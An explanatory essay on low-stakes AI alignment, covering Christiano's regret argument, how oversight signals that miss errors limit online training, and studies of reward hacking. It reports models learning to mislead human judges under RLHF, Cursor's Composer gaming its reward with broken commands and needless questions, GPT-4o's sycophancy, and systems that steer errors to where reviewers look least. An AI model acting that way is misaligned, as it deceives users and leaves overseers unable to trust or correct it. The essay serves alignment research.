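# Why low-stakes AI alignment depends on the quality of oversight

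## What does online training promise when no single decision matters much?

Low-stakes alignment is a subproblem of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It concerns systems that make many decisions, where a few bad decisions cannot cause serious harm. Developers can tolerate some mistakes because they have time to notice bad behaviour and train it away. Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, defined the subproblem in 2021. He argued that when the stakes are low, the main remaining difficulty is finding a good training objective.

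A neural network's behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, developers let the system act, give its behaviour a score called the reward, and adjust the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more common. A computer can sometimes work out the reward, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests, but for most other work somebody has to judge the system's outputs. This judgement, made by people or with AI help, is the *oversight signal*, which training turns into reward. In a simple version that Christiano had worked on, people say which of two attempts at a task is better, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system trains on the predictions.

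Researchers often divide alignment into two problems. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call them reward misspecification, where the reward fails to match what the developer wants, and goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is right but the system stops following the intended goal in unfamiliar situations. Many people call roughly the same pair "outer" and "inner" alignment. Much of the inner problem comes from *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives in use. A medical assistant trained on the records of adults will eventually get a question about an infant, and good scores on adults don't guarantee a good answer.

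Most AI models stop learning before they reach the public. Praising a chatbot for a good answer doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026. *Online training* means continuing to train a system, while it is in use, on the decisions that actually arise. A few companies already do this. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on which suggestions programmers accept or reject, and Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar process for Composer, Cursor's commercial coding agent. In a loop that takes about five hours, Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into reward, updates the weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it. Cursor trains on live data to remove distribution shift, the mismatch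 between training and real use, because simulated environments reproduce a programmer's computer quite well but the programmer's behavior rather badly. The reported gains were modest, with 2.28% more of the agent's edits surviving in the code and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

### Christiano's definition

Informally, a setting is low-stakes if all that matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it.

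A system receives inputs x[1], x[2], …, x[T] and answers them with outputs y[1], y[2], …, y[T], so T is the total number of decisions. Let U[t](y) be the expected utility, meaning how well everything turns out on average, if the system gives output y at step t *and behaves as an aligned system at every step afterwards*. (Christiano also assumes that the system sometimes acts at random, so that these expectations make sense for outputs it would rarely choose.)

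The clause about later steps counts only the lasting consequences of each decision itself, not whatever the system may do wrong later. Suppose a coding agent picks a clumsy database layout. If an aligned successor could repair it in an afternoon, the decision counts as the loss of an afternoon's work. If the agent instead deletes the only copy of the data, no successor can recover it, so the whole loss counts against that decision.

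Two quantities then describe how well the setting tolerates mistakes. The *stakes bound*, ρ, is the most that U[t] can differ between two possible outputs at a single step, which limits the harm one decision can do. The *latency*, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, so developers can train on everything up to step t in time for decision t + k.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system of equal ability would have achieved, where O means "up to a constant factor". The shortfall is called the *regret*. The product ρk is the total damage the system could do before retraining takes effect, and the goal is meaningful only if that damage is small compared with everything at stake.

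Latency is measured in decisions made between updates, and these add up quickly. A hypothetical product with Tab's traffic and Composer's five-hour loop would make about 83 million of them, all from the same weights, so one fault could show up in every relevant case at once. Even if ρ is tiny for each suggestion, the product is low-stakes only if the developer can tolerate 83 million bad ones. Christiano sets a broader requirement that all the AI systems in the world, acting together, must be unable to corrupt the training process or seize control of resources before retraining changes their behaviour.

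### The regret argument

The expectation that regret grows only with the square root of T comes from online learning theory, which studies learners that must act before they get feedback. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) introduces the idea with a guessing game. In each round, an adversary secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference. Regret is the player's total loss minus the total loss of the best single guess in hindsight. If the player always guesses the average of the previous numbers, regret after T rounds never exceeds 4 + 4 ln T, whatever the adversary does. That is less than 32 after a thousand rounds, or about 0.03 a round, and less than 60 after a million.

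That result holds even if the future doesn't resemble the past. The best guess in hindsight changes less and less as the rounds go on, so a player who tracks it can't do much worse than that guess would have.

Harder problems have a similar guarantee with a slower rate. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, proves it for online gradient descent, a close relative of the method that trains neural networks. After each round, the learner takes a small step in the direction that would have reduced the last loss, and these steps shrink over time. If the losses are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, so that heading downhill always leads towards the lowest point), regret over T rounds is at most 1.5 × GD√T, where D is the width of the space of options and G is the steepest slope a loss can have. The product GD limits how much the choice of option can matter in one round, roughly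 as ρ does for Christiano. Hazan also shows that no algorithm can make worst-case regret grow more slowly than √T.

Christiano connects this theory to the whole future value of an AI system's behaviour. He works through the case k = 1, where the system retrains after every decision. The actual system's output at step t is y[t], and the output of an equally capable aligned system is y\*[t].

Regret is the difference between what a system that was aligned throughout would achieve and what the actual system achieves. The first is U[1](y\*[1]), because that expression assumes aligned behaviour at every later step. The second is U[T](y[T]), because by the last step it includes all the choices the system actually made.

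Next comes an identity that links neighbouring steps. Giving the actual output now and being aligned from the next step on has the same expected value as arriving at the next step and taking the aligned action there:

U[t+1](y\*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t])

Both sides describe the same course of events. Now add up, over all the steps, how much worse the actual output was than the aligned one:

Σ ( U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) )

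By the identity, each subtracted term cancels with the first term of the next step. Only the first and last terms remain, and their difference is the regret. For example, suppose an aligned system would earn 100. The actual system's first output lowers the best total still achievable to 98, its second leaves it unchanged, and its third lowers it to 97. The losses are 2, 0 and 1, which sum to 3, the difference between 100 and 97.

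So a question about a whole deployment reduces to a sum of one-step comparisons, which online learning theory can bound. If developers could compute U[t](y) exactly, they could use it as the reward. Each step's loss would vary by at most ρ, and with convex losses and a fixed target the total regret would be O(ρ√T).

Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision, ρ/√T. If ρ is one dollar and we ignore the constant factor, ten thousand decisions cost at most $100 in total, or an average of one cent each. A million decisions cost at most $1,000, or a tenth of a cent each. The total keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions.

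Christiano says little about k > 1, beyond expecting it to work in basically the same way. His formula sets a weak target when k is large. It allows an average loss of ρk/√T, which drops below ρ, the most a single decision can lose, only after k² decisions. For the hypothetical coding product with 83 million decisions per update, that would take about 47,000 years. The theory permits a much better bound if all the decisions between two updates are treated as one big decision with stakes of ρk. There are T/k of these big decisions, so the square-root rule gives a total loss of ρk√(T/k), or ρ√(kT). Orabona reaches the same dependence for learners whose feedback arrives late, with optimal regret of order √(τT) for a delay of τ rounds. At that rate, the allowed average loss falls below ρ soon after the first update.

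### What happens to distribution shift

The regret argument means that developers don't have to anticipate the difficult cases before release, as they do in ordinary training. When the inputs change, say because a programming language gets a new version, the system may perform badly for a while. It then adapts by training on its bad decisions, which are limited in number and each add at most ρ to the total loss. Hazan's theorem holds even when the next cost function looks nothing like the earlier ones.

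Textbook regret compares the learner with the best *fixed* choice in hindsight, whereas Christiano compares the system with an aligned counterpart that improves alongside it. This difference did not worry him. He argued that similar methods give bounds against benchmarks that change over time, and he would also be content with a bound against the most competent aligned model at the end of training. Even a fixed neural network is a far more flexible benchmark than a fixed guess in a number game, since it can respond differently to every input.

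Online training doesn't help when a single decision can be ruinous. Buhl and colleagues describe low-stakes alignment as alignment averaged over many actions, and high-stakes alignment as also covering a small number of worst-case actions. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the extreme example of a system that behaves well except in one of every quadrillion decisions, when it tries to kill everyone. Its average behavior would be excellent, but retraining it after that decision would be too late, and such a decision might never appear in the training data beforehand.

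A situation can be dangerous even when each decision has low stakes. A *diffuse failure* is harm that comes from many small bad actions, none of them serious or conclusive alone. Unlike a catastrophic act, which is over before anyone can retrain the AI, a diffuse failure leaves plenty of time to retrain. It does damage only if the training signal keeps failing to penalize the actions that cause it. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. He thought AI could still do enormous harm there if people could not understand the steps.

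### Why study the easy case first?

Christiano focused on the low-stakes setting because he wanted a subproblem that was clearly no harder than the full one and precise enough to show whether a proposed solution works. He did not claim that all real deployments are low-stakes. "Find a good objective" is too imprecise because it doesn't specify how good the objective has to be or on which inputs. In the low-stakes setting, it has to be good enough on the decisions that come up. He also suspected that finding a good objective would require extracting the model's knowledge, which would be useful against catastrophes too. He did not yet know how to state the catastrophe half of the problem equally well.

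Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summarised the assumption as "let's ignore distributional shift for now". He expected it to be false in practice but valued it in the hope that a solution to the easy problem would help with the hard one. Shah compared it with an obvious alternative, assuming that the AI system is trying to optimise the true reward. That alternative makes an assumption about the very system researchers are supposed to produce, whereas the low-stakes assumption concerns the environment and is harder for researchers to exploit unfairly. Christiano agreed that this captured much of the appeal. In the interview with Filan, he compared assumptions about the algorithm to a "magical ingredient" and said that research drifts towards designs that rely mostly on that ingredient. Whether Christiano isolated the right part of the problem is still in dispute.

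### Where the argument is weaker

The √T bound is a theorem only for convex losses, and neural network losses are not convex. Christiano acknowledged this and offered a heuristic argument instead. Failing to find the best possible network hurts aligned and misaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best network that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method already needs an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one, and that explanation would provide most of what a regret bound requires.

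*Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) proves that average regret can shrink like 1/√T without convexity, provided the learner has an oracle, a subroutine that solves the underlying optimisation problem outright. However, nobody has such an oracle for large networks.

Christiano said in 2021 that the experiments he knew of broadly fitted the theory, and that he would revise his view if others didn't. Some newer evidence is less encouraging. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that language models gradually lose the ability to learn new things over long training, which is different from forgetting old ones. The effect appeared in models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting embeddings), and earlier in the smaller ones. These models are tiny by current standards, and the later onset in bigger ones is mildly reassuring. Developers could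 presumably also restart from an earlier copy that still learns well. Still, the promise that a system "will eventually adapt" depends on the network remaining able to learn, which is an empirical question.

The argument departs furthest from practice in assuming a perfect objective. Nobody can compute U[t](y), and which of two decisions is better may depend on facts that no feedback will settle for years. Christiano responded by weakening the requirement, so that the system only has to do as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people can judge now, rather than on every possible course of events. He thought this left the basic picture intact and concluded that the main difficulty was probably the objective itself. In practice, developers train on an oversight signal instead of U[t], and the bound changes if that signal misses some errors.

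Cursor saw this on a small scale when training Composer. At first the company discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so a broken command never drew a negative reward. Training then favoured broken commands on tasks where Composer was likely to fail. Later, Composer drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues report that monitoring caught the decline in edits, and that Cursor changed the reward in both cases. More training on the old reward would have strengthened both habits.

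## What happens to the promise when the oversight signal misses errors?

Cursor could repair Composer's reward because its engineers noticed a problem. When nobody notices a fault, training keeps rewarding it, and the regret bound has to include the damage it causes.

Buhl and colleagues give the extended bound in a footnote. Their paper sketches a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. With an imperfect oversight signal, they suggest, the regret is

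O(ρk√T + ρεT)

The stakes bound ρ, the latency k and the number of decisions T mean the same as before. The *error rate*, ε, is the share of decisions that remain wrong after training because the oversight signal does not correct them. (Buhl and colleagues write ε′ here, and keep ε for the slightly higher rate they allow during deployment.)

The extra term comes from splitting the sum in Christiano's argument, which adds up the value lost at each decision. On most decisions the signal ranks the possible outputs correctly, so training on it works as well as training on their true value, and the losses total at most about ρk√T. On the other εT decisions, a wrong output earns at least as much reward as the right one, so training doesn't correct the mistake. Each of these decisions loses at most ρ, so together they lose at most ρεT. This is a simplification, because a single network learns from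 all the decisions, and an error it learns from one may affect others.

The term ρk√T represents the loss from learning, and ρεT represents the loss from uncorrected errors. Suppose one decision can lose at most one unit of value (ρ = 1), retraining takes effect after ten decisions (k = 10), 1% of decisions stay wrong (ε = 0.01), and the hidden constants are all one.

| Decisions | Cost of learning | Cost of uncorrected errors | Total per decision |
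|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.011 |

Early on, nearly all of the loss comes from learning. After a hundred million decisions, more than 90% of it comes from uncorrected errors. The average loss per decision keeps falling but never drops below ρε = 0.01.

The two losses are equal when k√T = εT, or T = (k/ε)². In the example, that is (10/0.01)², or a million decisions. The bound on the stakes cancels out, so lowering the stakes reduces both losses without changing the point at which they are equal.

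Faster retraining reduces only the loss from learning. If the developer retrained after every decision, the fastest possible schedule, the total loss after a hundred million decisions would fall from 1,100,000 to 1,010,000, or about 8%. Halving the error rate would reduce the total by 500,000. Under the tighter bound for delayed feedback, where the loss from learning is ρ√(kT), the loss from missed errors overtakes it even sooner, after k/ε², or 100,000, decisions.

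A better training algorithm can't remove the linear term in general. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that gets comparisons from M sources, such as human raters, over K rounds. Here ω is the most that any one source's preferences can deviate from an ideal judge's, added up over all the rounds. The paper gives an algorithm with regret of about √(K/M) + ω and proves that no algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of those two terms, ignoring constants and logarithms. If every rater is biased in the same direction by a fixed amount each round, ω grows in proportion to K, and adding raters shrinks √(K/M) without reducing ω.

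Shi and colleagues also constructed a case in which a learner that treats biased labels as unbiased does much worse. Its regret can reach ω√K, capped at the most it could possibly lose. So ρεT may understate the loss for a developer who doesn't allow for bias at all.

### Four ways for the signal to be wrong

The number of errors that survive training depends on how the oversight signal goes wrong. Suppose a retailer uses an AI system to analyse whether a discount raised sales, and a reviewer scores each analysis.

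A reviewer who sometimes clicks the wrong button will give some sound analyses bad scores and some poor ones good scores, regardless of their content. This random noise averages out. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much of this noise training can tolerate. They trained language models on short Python problems, where running tests gives an accurate reward, and then deliberately corrupted the reward. In their main experiment, with probability p, they reversed every test result for all of a model's attempts at a problem. On average, this multiplies the push that training gives the model by 1 − 2p, so at 20% noise the push is 60% as strong but still in the right direction. An 8-billion-parameter model finished within one percentage point of its noise-free score at every noise level tested up to 20%, although the margin of error at 20%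 allowed for a loss of nearly three points. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) give a general rule for this kind of noise. Let J be the share of good solutions the checker accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts. When J is positive, bad solutions die out, and noise affects only how long that takes. When J is zero, the mixture of good and bad drifts. When J is negative, bad solutions take over. Rad and colleagues derived the rule from a simplified model of training. In experiments on Python tasks with artificial noise, the direction of training changed at J = 0, as predicted. The rule also helps to sort out errors that aren't random when it is applied to one kind of mistake at a time.

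Suppose the analysis counts some orders twice, and the reviewer rechecks the totals in only one report out of twenty. Sound analyses always pass and faulty ones pass 95% of the time, so J is 0.05. Training still corrects the mistake, but in the late stages of Rad and colleagues' idealised equations, the mistake takes about four and a half times as long to fade as it would with a reviewer who always caught it. A stable business can tolerate that delay. If the retailer reorganises its records every few months and new versions of the mistake keep appearing, training may never catch up.

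Suppose the analysis leaves out everyone who closed their account during the sale. The reviewer reads only the finished report, which looks fine, so the faulty analysis scores as well as a sound one. J is zero, and training does nothing to correct the omission. Collecting more reviews won't help, because everyone who reads the same report will miss the same customers. This is a *systematic error*, an error of judgement that goes in the same direction each time. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, and worry only about systematic ones.

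The reviewer may also prefer the mistake. An honest analysis might conclude that the discount raised sales by between 1% and 9%. If the reviewer gives a higher score to a report that says 5%, J is negative and each update makes false precision more common. Faster retraining then does harm because the system learns the wrong habit sooner. The simple bound doesn't account for this because it treats ε as fixed. For errors that the reviewer prefers, ε starts low and rises with training.

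### How much damage do systematic errors do?

The best evidence on systematic errors comes from tasks with a known right answer, where researchers can compare the reward with the truth. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a deliberately faulty checker. When they used an accurate checker instead, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

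When the checker also accepted answers that were close but not correct, the models learned to produce approximate answers. By about step 50 nearly every attempt earned full reward, which left little to learn from, and accuracy levelled off below what an accurate checker had produced. An error that the signal misses may therefore persist and also stop the system from learning the correct method.

In another test, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly correct working, and accuracy again levelled off. When it was "python", they started writing Python-like code and inventing its output instead of doing the arithmetic, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

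Rejecting correct answers did much less harm. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Of the two models trained with it, one learned to answer in Chinese, and the other fooled the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both still improved at arithmetic, but later than they otherwise would have.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of these results. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses and restricted it to near misses on one side of the true answer, so that it accepted strictly fewer wrong answers. The results got worse, apparently because the reward now pushed the models consistently towards overestimating or underestimating. The J rule is therefore of limited use to developers. It works if the checker's error rates stay constant, but a model that learns to trigger a fault changes those rates as it trains.

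Occasional accurate checks helped. With a perfect checker on one step in ten, progress that would have plateaued was mostly only delayed. Preventing the collapse required a perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the faulty checker still ended up accepting nearly everything, because the models learned to satisfy both checkers at once.

These faults were artificial, and natural ones can be milder. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors in a test suite that people use for training. The suite has about three tests per programming problem, and some wrong programs pass them every time. Zhang trained some copies of a small model on the original tests and others on a separate set of about a hundred tests per problem. On new problems, the copies trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on average. About 48% of the wrongly rewarded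 programs contained real bugs, and the rest reflected things like quirks in the tests. But the models did not learn to exploit the gaps. Wrong programs passed at about their long-run rate from the start, and the rate did not rise over 400 training steps in any of the three model families tested. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs.

The errors neither spread nor went away, as we would expect if there were no pressure. However, the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. A stronger model might find gaps that these models did not.

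Many developers use AI judges where no test suite exists, but these judges have their own systematic errors. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. These were single runs, and they don't show how much of the drop came from how often the judges erred and how much from which errors they made.

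### The errors that remain

Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in every thousand analyses, and reviewers can recognise 90 of them. Training removes 89 of those 90, leaving 11 mistakes and cutting the error rate from 10% to 1.1%. Reviewers used to catch nine mistakes in ten, but now they catch only one in eleven. They are as careful as before, but training has removed almost all the mistakes they could recognise.

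The remaining errors are therefore not a random sample of the original ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that the agents' mistakes may not resemble human ones, so experience of reviewing people's work may not transfer well.

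Developers can produce the same effect by hand. When a model finds a way to cheat on a coding task, they fix the task and train the model again. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that this process probably leaves the cheats that are harder to catch. It lists as an open question whether repeated fixes would produce increasingly complex cheats.

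Errors that cluster can also be easier to find if somebody has a better check. Before training the model, Zhang sampled programs from it and marked the problems where some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This audit took little effort and predicted quite well which problems would later give undeserved reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But it required the extra tests. For the retailer, the equivalent would be a second reviewer who goes back to the raw data, and for much advanced work nobody can provide such a check yet.

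### Who decides where the failures fall?

A typical guarantee from learning theory is that a system will be right on all but a fraction ε of inputs. This limits how often the system makes mistakes, but not which decisions they affect. In its research agenda, UK AISI points out that standard theory treats the failures as randomly distributed, in line with the underlying data, whereas the worst case for safety is a capable model that controls where they occur.

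A 1% error rate over a million decisions produces 10,000 mistakes. These might be scattered across the retailer's business, where most would concern trivial matters, or they might all fall on the 10,000 analyses that decide whether a product is safe to sell. If an ordinary mistake costs a hundredth of ρ, scattered mistakes would cost 100ρ in total, while mistakes concentrated in the safety analyses could cost up to 10,000ρ at the same error rate.

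The bound covers both possibilities because it assigns every error the full ρ. Buhl and colleagues have no good way to tell where the reward signal fails, so they assume that each remaining error has the worst possible result, as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it. They also suggest, more hopefully, that people may be less likely to miss more severe errors, in which case the remaining ones would be inconsequential. That seems plausible for accidents, since disasters attract attention, but much less plausible for a system that knows what its reviewers overlook and picks its errors accordingly.

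Even the worst-case figure depends on ρ holding in every situation the system can bring about. A long series of slanted analyses, each harmless alone, could leave the retailer one report away from closing its product-testing laboratory. The decision about that last report would no longer be low-stakes. The developer would have to account for such tipping points when setting ρ, including those the system creates.

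Measuring ε is difficult for a related reason. A developer might test reviewers on analyses written by people and find that they misjudge 1% of them. That rate may not hold for a trained system, whose analyses aren't a random sample of human work. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes this problem for debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Trained debaters could steer the judge towards strange questions, mostly ones that people get wrong. The judge might then be wrong most of the time, even though the 1% was accurate for ordinary questions. A reader of the post raised the more basic objection that many important questions have no answer key against which to measure ε.

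A system can also do harm without doing anything the signal counts as an error. The retailer's analyst has to choose a start date, a comparison group and a rule for excluding unusual orders, and several choices are usually defensible. If the system always picks the defensible combination that favours one supplier, each report is still correct, and a reviewer who checks for correctness will approve them all. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, call this the exploitable search problem. They argue that it arises even where no individual failure is catastrophic, because a reward that accepts many solutions lets the system choose among them, and it can exploit that freedom over time. In Christiano's accounting the favouritism still counts as regret, since an aligned system would have achieved more, but training does not penalise it if the signal measures only correctness. Pfau and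 Irving propose training systems in an adversarial game whose equilibrium leaves these choices unexploited.

Nobody has a general way to limit the harm from the errors that training leaves behind. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda lists as an open problem whether developers could restrict what a system can do in the remaining ε cases.

### A world that gets worse slowly

Christiano asked whether a low-stakes setting is dangerous enough to be worth studying, since many accounts of AI risk involve abrupt, irreversible events, which his assumption excludes.

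Even in a world full of safeguards, where no AI system can seize power overnight, things can still deteriorate through many small steps that people don't understand.

Small errors that oversight misses can add up to a large loss. If each day's decisions destroy a thousandth of the remaining value, hardly anyone will notice on a given day, but after a thousand days only about 37% of the original value will be left. Retraining the systems every night wouldn't correct these errors, because the training scores would come from people who had looked at each step and found nothing wrong.

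## Does training on human approval leave the errors people cannot see?

To test whether training on human approval pushes a system towards mistakes that people miss, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer and the judges don't. The earliest careful studies measured a simpler fault, in which the learned reward fails to predict what its own judges would say.

### Training too hard against a learned reward

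A *reward model* learns to predict people's judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a system trains against those predictions for a long time. Researchers already expected problems because of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Measuring these problems takes a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

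The imitation's score kept rising. The original's score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the original's score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the system has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). Roughly, α describes how much training helps at first, and β how quickly the imitation's errors eat up the gain. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out, and beyond that point the system is worse than it was before training. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so training against them could go further before it did harm.

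Ordinary random noise doesn't explain the fall in the true score. Gao and colleagues show that if the imitation's score were the true score plus well-behaved, independent noise, the true score would still rise, but more slowly than the imitation predicts. So either the noise had an unusual distribution or the system was finding outputs that the imitation scored too highly.

More labels helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Training four times on the same labels made no difference, while four times as many labels gave a clear improvement. This favors online training, which can keep supplying fresh labels on whatever the system currently produces. Fresh labels can help a reward model imitate its judge more accurately, but they can't correct the judge's own errors. This experiment had no such errors, because the large reward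 model both supplied the labels and defined which ones were correct.

Later work mostly extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the truth, reports the same curve for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length, one of the simplest features a system can exploit, did not fix the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the effect of the number of labels, which a developer would need to decide how many to buy.

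### Misleading the judges themselves

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied training on human approval, which is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks and paid people to judge outputs from before and after the training.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts, saw each question only once and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

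Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on the judgments of people who evaluated similar arguments without a time limit. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models. For the programming task, a pilot study had shown that people mostly check a program with two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

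| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements without a time limit | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the rise isn't explained by a change in which questions the model failed. With the first reward, judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, worse than chance.

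Training made the outputs harder to judge, even though the judges put in no less effort. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Incorrect programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but some from the trained model passed every test the judges thought of. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem.

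A control experiment supports the view that the flawed reward caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for correct answers, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

The programming result is the weaker of the two. A reward based on two easy tests is bound to miss some bugs, and with ten judges the rise in errors only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). But the reward's correlation with human verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63). The reading experiment had more judges and used common kinds of feedback, and its evidence is stronger (p = 0.003 for both rewards). All the models were small even for 2024, and the judges had less than an hour for each answer.

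Removing the time limit for the people who labeled the *training* data didn't prevent the problem, though. Approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points with the reward model trained on unhurried judgments and by 23.5 points with the one trained on Chatbot Arena data. The experiment can't show whether unhurried people share the same blind spots or the reward model just imitated them badly.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

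A much larger test happened by accident in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please users is called *sycophancy*.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for making the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal looked useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward, together with other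 changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The company gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The small group seemed to like it. But the comparison relied on the same kind of judgement that had gone into the reward, so it repeated the mistake it was supposed to catch, which is a risk for any company training on approval. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, because none of the ones used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released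 it, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI recovered quickly, and the episode lasted about five days. After two days of monitoring usage, internal signals and user feedback, OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The episode gives evidence both for and against the argument about low stakes. Reviewers preferred the mistake, so the approval signal rewarded it, and more training on that signal would have made it worse. But no single conversation did irreparable harm to the company or the world, an older version was available, and the company could correct the problem once people saw it. (The stakes may not have been low for an individual user whom the model encouraged to do something drastic.) The correction came from people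 who recognised the fault independently of the reward and overrode it, not from retraining on the existing signal. Flattery is also unusually easy to recognise, because hundreds of millions of people know what it sounds like.

### Products that retrain on their users

Cursor's products come much closer to Christiano's setting than OpenAI's update, which was an occasional release. Cursor reported that after live training, its Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Nearly all of the gain then came from showing programmers fewer suggestions they would have rejected. That is a real improvement for anyone who dislikes interruptions, but these figures don't measure whether the accepted code was correct.

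The same company's coding agent, Composer, learned the two shortcuts described earlier, broken commands and needless questions. AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (March 2026) called this behaviour more interesting than the engineering behind the five-hour loop. Jackson and colleagues are optimistic about it. In a simulation, they argue, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, so each attempt to cheat becomes something like a bug report.

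That holds for faults users notice in time. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit. By then they will notice if the agent keeps asking questions, but probably not if the new login page has a security hole. One of Cursor's measures of success is whether an edit stays in the code, and an edit with an undiscovered hole is as likely to stay as a sound one. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours between responses, so users would give feedback less often, but on complete results. This might expose more faults, because users would be judging whether the finished product works, but it would also delay retraining further.

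Neither of Cursor's accounts compares user approval with a careful independent check of the code, so it is unknown how many other shortcuts remain.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

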